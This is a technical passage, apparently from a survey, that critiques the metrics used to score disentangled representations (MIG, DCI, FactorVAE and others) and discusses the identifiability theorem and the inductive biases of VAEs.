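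The FactorVAE score uses a simpler classifier, based on a majority vote. The researcher draws a batch of 64 images that share the value of one factor, then finds the unit whose variance within the batch is smallest relative to its variance over the whole dataset. The classifier assigns each unit the factor that was most often shared when that unit was selected. The score is the share of batches for which the selected unit's assigned factor is correct.

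To compute the interventional robustness score (IRS), the researcher holds a unit's own factor fixed, changes another factor, and records the largest shift in the unit's average activation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this shift to the largest shift that occurs when no factor is fixed.

None of these methods assumes a particular relation between units and factors, but the classifier in the BetaVAE score can succeed even when one unit carries both factors. In the mixed code, u1 = 2A + B. If colour is fixed, only shape changes u1, and the average difference in u1 between paired images is about 0.5. If shape is fixed, colour changes u1 by twice as much, and the average is about 1. With 64 pairs per batch, a cut-off between these averages identifies the fixed factor more than 99 per cent of the time, so the code gets a near-perfect score. The FactorVAE score would be little better than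 chance here, because u1 is usually the steadier unit whichever factor is fixed.

Carbonneau and colleagues found the same fault in a larger code, where the factors were arranged in a ring and each unit was an equal mixture of two neighbouring factors. The BetaVAE score stayed perfect because fixing each factor reduced the variation in a different pair of units. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tested a hand-made rotated code, which scored 0.96 on BetaVAE and 0.34 on FactorVAE. A random code scored 0.34 on BetaVAE and 0.33 on FactorVAE.

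### Bins, trees and noise

Binning can make the table itself wrong. Suppose that a factor takes the values 1 to 10 equally often, and that one unit equals the cube of the factor. The unit determines the factor exactly, so if no other unit is informative, MIG should be 1. But if the unit's activations, which run from 1 to 1,000, are sorted into ten bins of equal width, the cubes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all fall in the first bin, while the other six values get a bin each. The estimated mutual information is then 2.52 bits instead of 3.32, and MIG is 0.76 instead of 1. With 20 bins, the same model gets a MIG of 0.86.

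Using many more bins fixes this example, but when each bin holds only a few images, even a noise unit seems informative, because so few images rarely spread evenly across the factor's values. A common approximation for the size of this error, in bits, is (number of bins − 1) × (number of factor values − 1) / (1.39 × number of images). For 20 bins, a factor with 40 values and 10,000 images, that is about 0.05 bit, which is harmless. With only 100 images, the formula gives more than 5 bits, roughly the whole entropy of the factor, so the approximation no longer holds and the estimate is worthless.

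The bins also affect how much noise in the activations changes a score. Carbonneau and colleagues began with a perfect code for eight factors and gradually replaced it with random numbers. The scores based on mutual information dropped quickly, because a little noise can push an activation into the next bin. Ideally, a score for modularity or compactness would fall slowly, since each unit still tracks only one factor, though less precisely.

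DCI held up better under moderate noise, partly because of an artifact. When only noise remained, the version with a Lasso still gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3. The Lasso penalty sets many weights to zero more or less arbitrarily, and the few that remain look like clean links between single units and single factors. An informativeness score near zero would reveal this, so the disentanglement and completeness scores mean little without it.

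A Lasso can also give misleading completeness scores when units are duplicated. In another of Carbonneau and colleagues' tests, each factor had two or four identical units. MIG and SAP were 0 and disentanglement was 1, as in the toy example. Completeness was 1 with a Lasso, but with a random forest it was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four. The Lasso probably put all its weight on one copy, which doesn't worsen its objective.

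Hsu and colleagues scored three models with random forests and found that DCI was highly sensitive to the trees' maximum depth. A shallow tree can use only a few units, which makes a code look cleaner than it is. They recommend choosing the depth that gives the best predictions of the factors on held-out images, and point out that some earlier work never tuned it.

Scores can also mislead when the relation between unit and factor is curved. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports a test in which the relation became steadily less linear while each factor kept its own unit. Scores that use binned mutual information generally did badly, as did SAP and the Lasso version of DCI. BetaVAE and Modularity stayed stable, as did EDI, a new score the paper proposes. Replacing the bins with the KSG estimator, which measures how close each data point lies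 to its nearest neighbours, improved MIG. This version still declined once the relation was strongly curved.

Hsu and colleagues use the same type of estimator in InfoMEC, their set of three replacements for DCI. They divide each mutual information by the entropy of the factor, so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. InfoM, for modularity, takes the largest entry in a unit's row as a share of the row's total, averages these shares over units, and rescales the result so that an even spread gives 0:

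InfoM = (average share − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

InfoC does the same for the columns and measures compactness. InfoE is the share of each factor's uncertainty that a linear probe on all the units removes, averaged over factors. The researchers prefer a share to a gap because entries below the second largest don't affect a gap. A unit that mixes two of eight factors evenly and a unit that mixes all eight evenly both have a gap of 0, but the first should score higher. The first unit scores 0.43 on InfoM and 0.67 on DCI disentanglement.

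In their tests, InfoM and InfoC changed drastically with the number of bins but hardly at all with the number of neighbours in the estimator. InfoMEC thus avoids the problem with binning, but it keeps a weakness of Modularity, because its average counts all units equally. The researchers first remove units whose activations barely vary, which raised InfoM from 0.47 to 0.71 for a β-VAE trained on Falcor3D. A unit that varies a lot but carries only noise would still pass this filter.

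The absolute values can also mislead, because the same model can score very differently on two metrics. On average over four datasets, a plain autoencoder scored 0.40 on InfoM and 0.12 on DCI disentanglement. On Falcor3D, the β-VAE and the researchers' own method both scored 0.71 on InfoM, but on DCI disentanglement their method scored 0.50 and the β-VAE 0.32. Across all their models, the two scores' rankings had a correlation of 0.80, so they can identify large differences between models but can't settle close ones.

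### Information that no single entry records

Each entry in the table covers one unit and one factor, so a factor stored jointly in several units can go unnoticed. Let u1 = A, let u2 be a coin toss, and let u3 be 1 when A and the coin toss differ and 0 otherwise. Neither u2 nor u3 alone provides any information about A, so their entries for A are 0, but together they determine A. MIG gives this code a perfect score for A, even though deleting u1 would not remove A from the model.

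*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) points out this gap and a second one. Existing scores match each factor to its most informative unit, even when that unit is already matched to another factor, which is how the mixed code gets a MIG of 1. The paper instead matches all factors at once, each to a different unit, using the same algorithm that matches slots to objects in CLEVR scenes.

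They then compute two scores. *Single-neuron classification* measures how accurately the matched unit alone predicts its factor, after a correction for guessing. *Neuron knockout* compares two small neural networks that predict the factor, one from all the units and the other from all except the matched one. The score is how much less accurate the second network is. If only the matched unit encodes the factor, the second network should do no better than chance.

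A single unit rarely captured a factor on its own. For a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes, the matched units scored 19.9 out of 100 on average, while the network with all the units was 99.8 per cent accurate. Removing the matched unit caused a drop of only 8 points. The best single-unit result on that dataset, 68.3, came from a model trained with some factor labels.

Mahon and colleagues take these results as evidence that information is spread across many units in complicated ways, but some of the spread may be simpler. A linear classifier on all the units of the same β-VAE reached 79 per cent, so a weighted sum could recover much of what the matched units lacked, as in a rotated code. Duplicate units would also produce a low knockout score, and the redundant toy code would score 0 although all of its units are clean. The single-unit score depends on binning too, because it sorts each unit's activations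 into as many bins as the factor has values.

To check whether their scores were useful, the researchers withheld some combinations of shape and size from training and tested whether a classifier could recognise them from the model's code. Across three datasets, the single-unit score correlated at 0.85 with success on this task, compared with 0.72 for knockout, 0.57 for MIG, 0.46 for DCI disentanglement and 0.11 for IRS. However, almost all models failed on dSprites and MPI3D, so these correlations depend heavily on 3D Shapes. On that dataset alone, MIG reached 0.80 and completeness 0.82, close to the single-unit score's 0.85.

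Eastwood and colleagues add explicitness to DCI to measure how easily a factor can be read from a code. They train probes ranging from very simple to very flexible and plot prediction error against flexibility. If the simplest probe does as well as any other, explicitness is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from chance level to zero as the probes become more flexible, explicitness is 0. This separates how much information a code contains about a factor from how hard that information is to extract, which using a single probe would mix together.

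Their clearest example is a code in which every unit is an almost even mixture of all the factors. In theory it has a disentanglement of 0 and an explicitness of 1, like the rotated code. Explicitness was also the better predictor of practical use. Across 30 autoencoders trained on MPI3D, its correlation with the performance of linear probes on new tasks was 0.96, while that of disentanglement was much weaker. This is expected because the new tasks used weighted sums and cut-offs of the same factors, which a linear probe can handle in any rotation. Explicitness does depend on the type of probe. The evenly mixed code scored 1.0 with neural networks but 0.72 with random forests, which split on one unit at a time and so have difficulty undoing a rotation.

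### How far the scores agree

Despite these differences, the scores rank trained models in somewhat similar orders. Locatello and colleagues compared seven scores across the thousands of VAEs in their study. On dSprites and two of its variants, all except Modularity and, to some extent, IRS were strongly correlated. On the other datasets, the correlation was mild. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were especially close to each other, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement.

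The second pair is odd, given that MIG measures compactness and the two scores disagree on the toy codes. To find out why, the researchers computed every summary from the same table. MIG, SAP and completeness then agreed closely with one another and less closely with disentanglement, as the definitions imply. SAP had seemed further from MIG than it is because the two are normally computed from different tables.

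Locatello and colleagues found that the models they trained tended either to give each factor its own unit, which makes both MIG and disentanglement high, or to mix several factors over several units, which makes both low. Codes with clean duplicates were less common. Estermann and colleagues saw something similar when they used MIG to steer the training of VAEs on dSprites. The resulting models had about as much DCI disentanglement as models steered by that score directly, so training had not exploited the loophole. The two scores therefore agreed partly because of how small VAEs tend to encode factors, and they may not agree for other kinds of network.

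Even among VAEs, different metrics can rank individual models differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled in images generated by varying their latent variables. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but the second scores higher on DCI disentanglement, with 0.94 against 0.77.

Disagreement between scores affects the choice of training settings. When the researchers picked settings by one score and judged the result by the same score on the same dataset, their choice did at least as well as a random one in 82 per cent of trials. When they judged it by a different score, the figure fell to 62 per cent. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on two other datasets, and some pairs of scores gave nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings of those combinations.

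Locatello and colleagues recommend applying the DCI summary to a table of tree importances or mutual information, and ideally to both. They found that scores were stable with 10,000 images but not with 100.

### Layers with hundreds of units

Nearly all of this evidence comes from VAEs with about ten latent variables, only slightly more than the number of factors. The same scores behave differently in a layer of an ordinary vision network, which has hundreds or thousands of units.

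Redundant units distort the mutual information gap (MIG) most. MIG falls to 0 for a factor when a second unit is as informative about it as the best one, and a wide layer usually has such a unit. A network could have two units for every factor, each responding to that factor alone, and still get a MIG near 0.

By contrast, the completeness given by two clean copies of a unit rises with the width of the layer, because the logarithm's base is the number of units. It is 0.5 in a layer of four units, 0.70 in a layer of ten and 0.89 in a layer of 512. Completeness values from layers of different widths are therefore not comparable.

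Wide layers also contain good matches by chance. Suppose a layer carries six independent factors of equal variance, and each unit is a random mixture of them that favours no factor. With ten units, the best match for a given factor typically has a squared correlation of 0.52 with it, and the second best 0.35. With 512 units, these rise to 0.89 and 0.85. Although neither layer is aligned with the factors, the wide one would seem to have nearly clean units if judged by the best match for each factor, and worse alignment than the narrow one if judged by the gap between the best and second-best matches.

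Scores that take an unweighted average over units, such as Modularity and InfoM, have the noise-unit problem on a larger scale. If 12 of 512 units track factors and the other 500 respond to texture or to nothing in particular, the average mainly reflects those 500.

Trees also work poorly with many units. Eastwood and colleagues scored the 512 units of a ResNet18, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and compared the results with scores for VAEs and raw pixels. Their probes were neural networks, linear classifiers on random features of the code, and random forests. The disentanglement scores on the photographed version of MPI3D were as follows:

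| Representation | Units | Neural network | Random features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 10 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | about 12,000 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

When the probe is a random forest, the raw pixels score as far more disentangled than any trained model, probably because the forest can choose from thousands of pixels and find some that are useful for only one factor. A pixel in a corner that the arm never reaches, for instance, changes with the background colour and little else. Such pixels can raise the score without any learning. The ResNet18 scores about the same as a plain VAE with two of the probes but more than three times as high with the third, so the table does not settle how well its units are aligned. The comparison also includes no untrained ResNet18, so it is unclear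 how much of even the lower figure, 0.15, is due to training.

Informativeness and explicitness also tend to rise with width. In the same study, an autoencoder with 10 units had an informativeness of 0.99 and an explicitness of 0.72 on MPI3D, and one with 500 units had 1.0 and 0.93. A linear probe on 500 units has more weights to fit. Eastwood and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a size score alongside the others, defined as the number of factors divided by the number of units. It is 0.7 for the small autoencoder and about 0.01 for the large one. Mahon and colleagues mention MED, a variant of DCI designed for codes with many dimensions.

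Readers can see from a size score that width may be a problem, but the score does not correct for it. To correct for width, a researcher needs to know what the same score would be for a layer of the same width without learned alignment. There are several ways to find this out.

Shuffling the factor values among the images removes any real relation between units and factors, so any score that remains is due to the estimator. This would reveal the score of 0.3 that a Lasso produces on pure noise, but it would not detect the random mixtures described above, because their units do carry information about the factors.

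An untrained network of the same design provides a baseline for a trained network's unit-to-factor score. Its units have the same number and kinds of inputs, and convolutional units respond to position, size and colour to some extent even without training. If the trained network scores no higher, its score reflects the architecture and the dataset. If it scores higher, training may have made the factors easier to read from the network in general, without aligning them with individual units.

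*Network Dissection* tested its concept counts with a random rotation, which separates these two explanations and works just as well with known factors. The rotation replaces each unit with a random weighted sum of all the units, chosen so that distances between activation vectors stay the same. An ordinary linear probe does just as well afterwards, because its own weighted sum can undo the rotation. If the unit-to-factor score falls clearly over many random rotations, that is evidence that the network's own units align with the factors. Without such a fall, even a high score is no evidence of alignment.

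If a few units have very large activations, they will dominate every rotated unit. The rotated layer then looks more redundant than the original for a reason unrelated to the factors, and this alone could lower MIG. Giving all units the same variance before rotating them reduces this problem.

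## Why images alone cannot fix which axes a model uses

Comparing a network's units with a random rotation of them can show that the units line up with the factors better than arbitrary directions do, but not why. The images alone cannot explain the alignment. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that images made from one set of independent factors could equally have come from another set, in which every new factor mixes all the old ones. A learner that sees only the images cannot tell which set the program used.

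### The theorem

Take two or more continuous factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are independent, so that their joint density is the product p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). According to the theorem, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the space of factor values onto itself, with both of these properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, at almost every point.

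The second property means that a change in any one of the old factors changes every new one.

Suppose the program draws x = g(z). A second program could start from the mixed factors ẑ = f(z), undo the mixing, and then draw as before, so that x = g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). Because ẑ has the same distribution as z, the two programs produce the same images equally often. A network with one clean unit for each entry of z has only mixed units when scored against ẑ, and vice versa.

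Collecting more images does not help, because the result holds even with unlimited data (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*).

### A rotation that leaves no trace

The simplest case has two factors, say size z₁ and brightness z₂, each following a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

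This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a cloud of points drawn from it looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new factor again has variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. For an image with a large object of average brightness, z = (1, 0) becomes ẑ = (0.71, −0.71). The second program converts that pair back to size 1 and brightness 0 and draws the same picture. Almost any other rotation angle would also work.

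This case matters in practice because the standard VAE penalises codes for differing from this same round bell curve. Duan and colleagues note that rotating the codes does not change this penalty, although other details of how VAEs work often favour particular axes.

### Factors that are not bell-shaped

A plain rotation can be detected if the factors have some other distribution. Two uniform factors fill a square evenly, and rotating it gives a tilted square. The new coordinates are dependent, because one can reach its extreme only when the other is near its middle. The coordinates of the rotated toy code are also dependent, because whenever A + B is 0, A − B must be 0 too.

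The proof avoids this by turning the factors into bell curves before rotating them:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that has that percentile on a standard bell curve.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For factors that are already uniform between 0 and 1, the first step changes nothing. With the 45-degree rotation, the point (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 0.99) on the bell-curve scale, then (0.70, 0.70) after rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.76). If z₁ alone rises to 0.84, the result is (0.92, 0.50). Changing one old factor has changed both new ones, yet over many images the new factors still fill the square evenly. The relation is also curved, so no weighted sum of the new factors recovers the old ones exactly. Images alone therefore don't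 guarantee that a linear probe will work, let alone that each factor has its own unit.

For step 3, Locatello and colleagues give a formula that produces a suitable matrix for any number of factors. The formula has one free parameter, which can take any value between 0 and 0.5, so there are infinitely many such maps.

The theorem assumes continuous factors. The standard datasets use finite grids, where similar mixing is possible. For example, two independent factors A and B might each have three equally common values, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The remainders of A + B and A − B after division by 3 are then also independent, each with three equally common values, and together they determine A and B. The theorem also assumes independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated factors but did not prove it.

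### The older result for mixed signals

Independent component analysis (ICA) faces the same problem. It tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as two voices from two microphones that each pick up both. If every mixture is a weighted sum and the signals don't follow bell curves, then, as with the tilted square, only the unmixed signals are independent. A method that searches for independence therefore finds them, up to their order and scale. Locatello and colleagues credit this result to Pierre Comon's 1994 work.

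When the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to recover the original signals. Locatello and colleagues trace this result to a 1999 paper on nonlinear ICA by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen. Any two continuous mixtures x₁ and x₂ can be turned into independent variables. If u₁ is the percentile of x₁, and u₂ is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁, then u₁ and u₂ are always independent, whatever the original signals were. But u₁ is just x₁ rescaled, so it mixes the original signals as much as x₁ does.

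The 2019 theorem adds an explicit way to construct factors that are completely mixed with the originals.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a method that finds the right factors for every possible program using only images, without assuming that some programs are more likely than others to have produced them. It doesn't show that a particular network trained on dSprites must have mixed units. Applying f also loses no information about the factors, since f can be inverted.

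A learner may be more likely to reach some solutions than others, a tendency known as an inductive bias. The second program in the proof needs an extra step to undo the mixing, so a network that learns simpler programs more easily might learn the first. Locatello and colleagues argue that success requires both an inductive bias and a dataset for which the solutions it favours match the true factors. So when a network trained only on images has aligned units, its architecture or training must be part of the reason.

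### The 12,000-model study

To see how well existing preferences worked, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths for each kind and 50 random seeds for each strength, making 12,600 models in total. Every model had ten latent variables and the same architecture. The datasets were dSprites and three variants of it, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). They later extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached much the same conclusions.

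All six methods add a penalty to the basic VAE or change one it already has. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the code can carry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, which measures dependence among the latent variables and is zero only if they are independent. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the latent variables to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. But the rotated bell curves are also independent with equal variance, so none of these penalties on dependence can by itself distinguish them from the original factors.

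Stronger penalties generally made the values in the randomly sampled codes less dependent on each other, as intended, but made the means, which researchers use as the units, more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. The sampled code is the mean plus noise, so a model can probably lower the dependence in its samples by adding noise that hides the correlation between its means.

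The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, averaged over metrics and datasets. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A lucky seed with poor settings often beat an unlucky seed with good ones. Some methods might have done better with a different range of settings, which the researchers had fixed in advance, but the scores would still have varied between seeds.

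Without labels, a user would need another way to identify the seeds that gave high disentanglement scores. The researchers found no consistent relation between these scores and the quantities available during training, including reconstruction error and total correlation. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled dataset and reusing them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3 per cent of trials when both datasets were evaluated with the same disentanglement score, and in 54.9 per cent when the score was different too. Even if the settings transferred perfectly, the user would still not know which seed to keep.

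The study also found that disentanglement had little benefit for later tasks. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the factors from each model's code. On dSprites and its variants, the classifiers tended to be more accurate for models with higher disentanglement scores, but this link was weaker or absent on other datasets. Part of the link may arise because the scores partly measure how much information the code contains.

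To test whether disentangled codes need fewer labels, Locatello and colleagues divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The test is rough, because a code that yields 30 per cent accuracy with 100 examples and 33 per cent with 10,000 gets a ratio of 0.91 even though it is of little use. They also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that they had not tested uses such as interpretability or fairness.

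### Choosing models by their agreement

Duan and colleagues addressed the selection problem with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which needs no factor labels. They assume that disentangled VAEs resemble one another, apart from the order and sign of their units, while VAEs whose units mix factors each do so differently. If so, a model whose units reappear in models trained from other seeds is probably disentangled.

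UDR compares two models using a table of how strongly each unit in one is related to each unit in the other. For each unit that carries information, it squares the strongest entry in that unit's row or column and divides by the sum of that row or column. The pair's score is the average of these results, and a model's final score is the median of its scores against other models.

Suppose two models each have two units. If the units match one to one, with correlations of 1 and 0, the score is 1. If one model's code is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, every correlation is 0.71 in absolute value. Each unit then contributes 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), and the score is about 0.35.

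Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, including the dSprites and 3D Shapes models from Locatello and colleagues' study. Its rankings correlated with those of four scores that use factor labels, at 0.54 on average. Comparing each model with models at all settings, instead of only those at its own setting, raised this to 0.60, close to the average correlation of 0.67 among the four labelled scores.

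UDR also predicted performance on later tasks. Its correlation with the fairness of a classifier was 0.8, compared with an average of 0.72 for the scores that use labels. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 66 per cent fewer steps to reach a 90 per cent success rate with the models UDR ranked best than with those it ranked worst. These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones on such tasks, but they do not establish that separating the factors caused the improvement.

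The method has several limits, most of which its creators list. A single good model among many that mix factors gets a low score because no other model matches it. A model that captures a few factors cleanly can outrank one that captures them all. The similarity measure suits factors that vary along a line, so it may work poorly for shape and circular factors. The central assumption has support for VAEs but may fail for other networks.

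UDR doesn't contradict the theorem, because it relies on inductive biases that VAEs share. If those biases led every model to the same wrong axes, UDR would give them all high scores. This could happen with correlated factors, which VAEs tend to mix. Agreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that training favours certain axes, but weaker evidence that those axes are the factors.

### What extra information leaves undetermined

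Extra information about the factors, or assumptions about how they produce images, can narrow the choice of axes. Some kinds still leave an ambiguity, and its form determines whether single units can align with the factors. Each factor can still have its own unit if only the order of the units is unknown, or if each unit may be rescaled separately, for instance by storing the cube of size instead of size. If an unknown rotation remains, a linear probe can still recover the factors, but there is no reason for single units to align with them. Some guarantees for classifiers leave a linear ambiguity of this kind. Nonlinear mixing can make the linear probe fail too.

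| What the learner has or assumes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Images from independent factors, with curved mixing allowed | Any mixing, straight or curved, that preserves the distribution |
| Weighted sums of independent bell-curve factors with equal variance | Rotation |
| Weighted sums of independent factors that are not bell-shaped | Order and scale |
| Enough exact labels for every factor, each assigned to a unit | Nothing, in principle |
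| Image pairs in which varying sets of factors change, with the number of changes known | Order, and a rescaling of each unit |
| Image pairs that always share the same factor | Mixing among the other factors |
| As few links as possible between factors and pixels | Mixing among factors that affect the same pixels |
| The same, with sufficiently varied links | Order, and a rescaling of each unit |

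### A few labels

Labels remove the ambiguity. In the bell-curve example, the original program assigns (1, 0) to an image, and the rotated program assigns (0.71, −0.71) to the same image. If a learner had everything right except the angle of rotation, the exact size and brightness of that one image would be enough to determine that angle.

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models to find out how many labels are enough in practice. They used dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB, and labelled either 100 images (about 0.01 per cent of dSprites) or 1,000.

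They first used the labels only to choose among models trained without them. On dSprites, rankings by MIG or DCI disentanglement from 100 labelled images generally agreed well with rankings from 10,000 test images, but rankings by Modularity did not. Scores from 100 images are unstable, but even scores that are far off can put models in roughly the right order if the errors are similar across models and the models differ enough.

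They then used most of the labels in training. An extra term in the objective rewarded the first unit for matching the first factor, the second unit for the second, and so on. With 100 labels, training this way beat using the labels only for selection in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. The advantage remained when they sorted the labels into at most five values per factor (64.8 per cent) or gave each label a 10 per cent chance of being random (67.5 per cent). It disappeared when they labelled only two of the factors, but returned with 1,000 of these partial labels. On SmallNORB, networks trained on the labels alone did worse than those that also learned from unlabelled images.

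Labels fix the axes according to the choices of whoever made the labels, such as whether to divide colour into hue and saturation or into red, green and blue.

### Pairs of images

A learner can also identify the axes without factor values if it is given pairs of images that differ in only some of the factors. In the bell-curve example, if two images have the same brightness but sizes that differ by 1, the difference between them is (1, 0) in the original code. In the rotated code, it is (0.71, −0.71), so both units change. Given that only one factor changed, the learner can reject the rotated code. With enough pairs that differ only in size and enough that differ only in brightness, the only rotations left are those that swap the two units or flip their signs.

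*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves a general version of this. Under its assumptions, knowing how many factors changed between the images in a pair, without knowing which, is enough to identify the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Such pairs may be easier to collect than labels, since an agent that watches an object move sees its position change while its colour stays the same.

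*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) considers training on pairs of images where the learner knows which attribute changed but not by how much. For example, the two views from a stereo camera always differ in viewpoint. According to the paper, such training does not in general guarantee that a model will separate all the factors.

Separation can fail, for example, if the images also vary in position, and the two images in each pair share a position but differ in size and brightness. A network could give position its own unit and still rotate size and brightness by an angle that depends on position. The pairs would not reveal this, because the decoded object stays in place as long as the position unit is fixed. But changing that unit alone would also change the object's size and brightness.

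A unit needs two properties to be labeled "position", which *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) calls consistency and restrictiveness. The position unit here is *consistent*, because holding it fixed also holds position fixed, but it is not *restrictive*, because changing it also affects other factors. According to the paper, pairs that share a factor guarantee consistency for that factor, and pairs in which only that factor changes guarantee restrictiveness.

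### Assumptions about which factors affect which pixels

Another approach keeps the images unlabelled and unpaired but makes an assumption about how the factors produce them. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of links between factors and pixels. A factor is linked to a pixel if changing the factor can change that pixel, meaning that the pixel's derivative with respect to the factor is non-zero for some image.

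Suppose a picture has 100 floor pixels and 100 wall pixels, and one factor sets the floor's hue while another sets the wall's. With one unit per factor, each unit affects 100 pixels, for a total of 200 links between units and pixels. If one unit instead carried the sum of the two hues and the other carried the difference, each would affect all 200 pixels, for a total of 400 links. A training penalty on the number of links would therefore favour the code with one unit per factor, even if the factors were not independent.

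The guarantee has a weaker and a stronger form. Both require the program to be smooth and reversible, and curved enough for its derivatives to vary sufficiently between images. Under these conditions, Zheng and colleagues prove that fitting the images with as few links as the true program separates groups of factors according to which pixels they affect, though factors within a group may still be mixed. If the patterns of links are varied enough to single out every factor, each group contains just one, and only the order of the factors and a rescaling of each remain undetermined. In simulations with small artificial programs, the method recovered the factors well when the links were varied enough and poorly when every factor affected every output.

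How much this helps depends on the dataset. The floor and wall hues in 3D Shapes affect mostly different pixels. In dSprites, all five factors affect mostly the same pixels because the shape can appear almost anywhere, so counting links gives little reason to prefer one set of axes.

Zheng and colleagues added their penalty to three existing methods: FactorVAE, which shares its name with a score; EncDiff, based on a diffusion model; and DisCo, based on a generative adversarial network. The penalty adds up the sizes of the derivatives instead of counting links, since a count is hard to optimise. They ran each method with three seeds and obtained these means and standard deviations on Cars3D and MPI3D:

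| Dataset and method | FactorVAE score, original | FactorVAE score, with penalty | DCI disentanglement, original | DCI disentanglement, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, FactorVAE | 0.708 ± 0.026 | 0.752 ± 0.040 | 0.135 ± 0.030 | 0.144 ± 0.053 |
| Cars3D, EncDiff | 0.779 ± 0.060 | 0.756 ± 0.041 | 0.250 ± 0.020 | 0.256 ± 0.011 |
| Cars3D, DisCo | 0.727 ± 0.106 | 0.789 ± 0.029 | 0.319 ± 0.031 | 0.320 ± 0.003 |
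| MPI3D, FactorVAE | 0.599 ± 0.064 | 0.639 ± 0.084 | 0.345 ± 0.047 | 0.384 ± 0.031 |
| MPI3D, EncDiff | 0.868 ± 0.033 | 0.881 ± 0.024 | 0.676 ± 0.018 | 0.667 ± 0.047 |
| MPI3D, DisCo | 0.396 ± 0.023 | 0.410 ± 0.122 | 0.306 ± 0.079 | 0.324 ± 0.059 |

The mean rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, but only one change, from 0.708 to 0.752, was larger than both of its standard deviations, and only slightly. With three seeds, these results are weak evidence that the penalty helps on either dataset. The choice of base method made a much bigger difference. On MPI3D, EncDiff without the penalty had nearly twice the DCI disentanglement of the other two methods with it. On Cars3D, no version exceeded 0.32, so by this measure the units remained largely mixed.

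The researchers also tried penalising the activations, which encourages most units to be near zero for each image. This usually did worse than penalising the links, and on Cars3D it cut FactorVAE's mean score from 0.708 to 0.501, with a standard deviation of 0.434. Part of the reason may be that these factors are dense, so a unit that tracks one of them would not be near zero for most images.

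## What pushes factors onto single units

Images alone cannot determine which axes a network uses, so when units do line up with the factors, something else must favour that alignment. Researchers have worked out how three features of networks could do this: the noise that a VAE adds to its code, nonlinear functions that act on each unit separately, and a penalty on activity in units that cannot take negative values.

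### The shape of a VAE's noise

The noise that a VAE adds to one latent variable is independent of the noise in the others. This is known as a *diagonal posterior* because its covariance matrix is zero off the diagonal. With two latent variables, the samples for one image form an ellipse that can be stretched along either axis but not tilted.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that restricting the encoder to a diagonal posterior, whose ellipses line up with the code's axes, gives the VAE preferred axes. If the encoder could also produce tilted ellipses, rotating the whole code would leave the training objective unchanged, because the bell curve in the penalty is the same in every direction. Under the restriction, a rotation can make the reconstructions worse.

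This happens because a VAE has limited precision to divide among its latent variables. For a latent variable that carries information, the penalty grows with −log σ², where σ² is the variance of its noise, so halving the noise variance adds the same amount to the penalty for every such latent variable. The model therefore does best when it uses more precision where noise would damage the picture most. Suppose that one unit of the first latent variable changes the picture by c₁, measured as the length of the difference in pixel values, and one unit of the second changes it by c₂. If the two changes affect different pixels, the noise causes an average squared error of c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂². If the penalty holds σ₁²σ₂² at 1, the smallest possible value of this error is 2c₁c₂.

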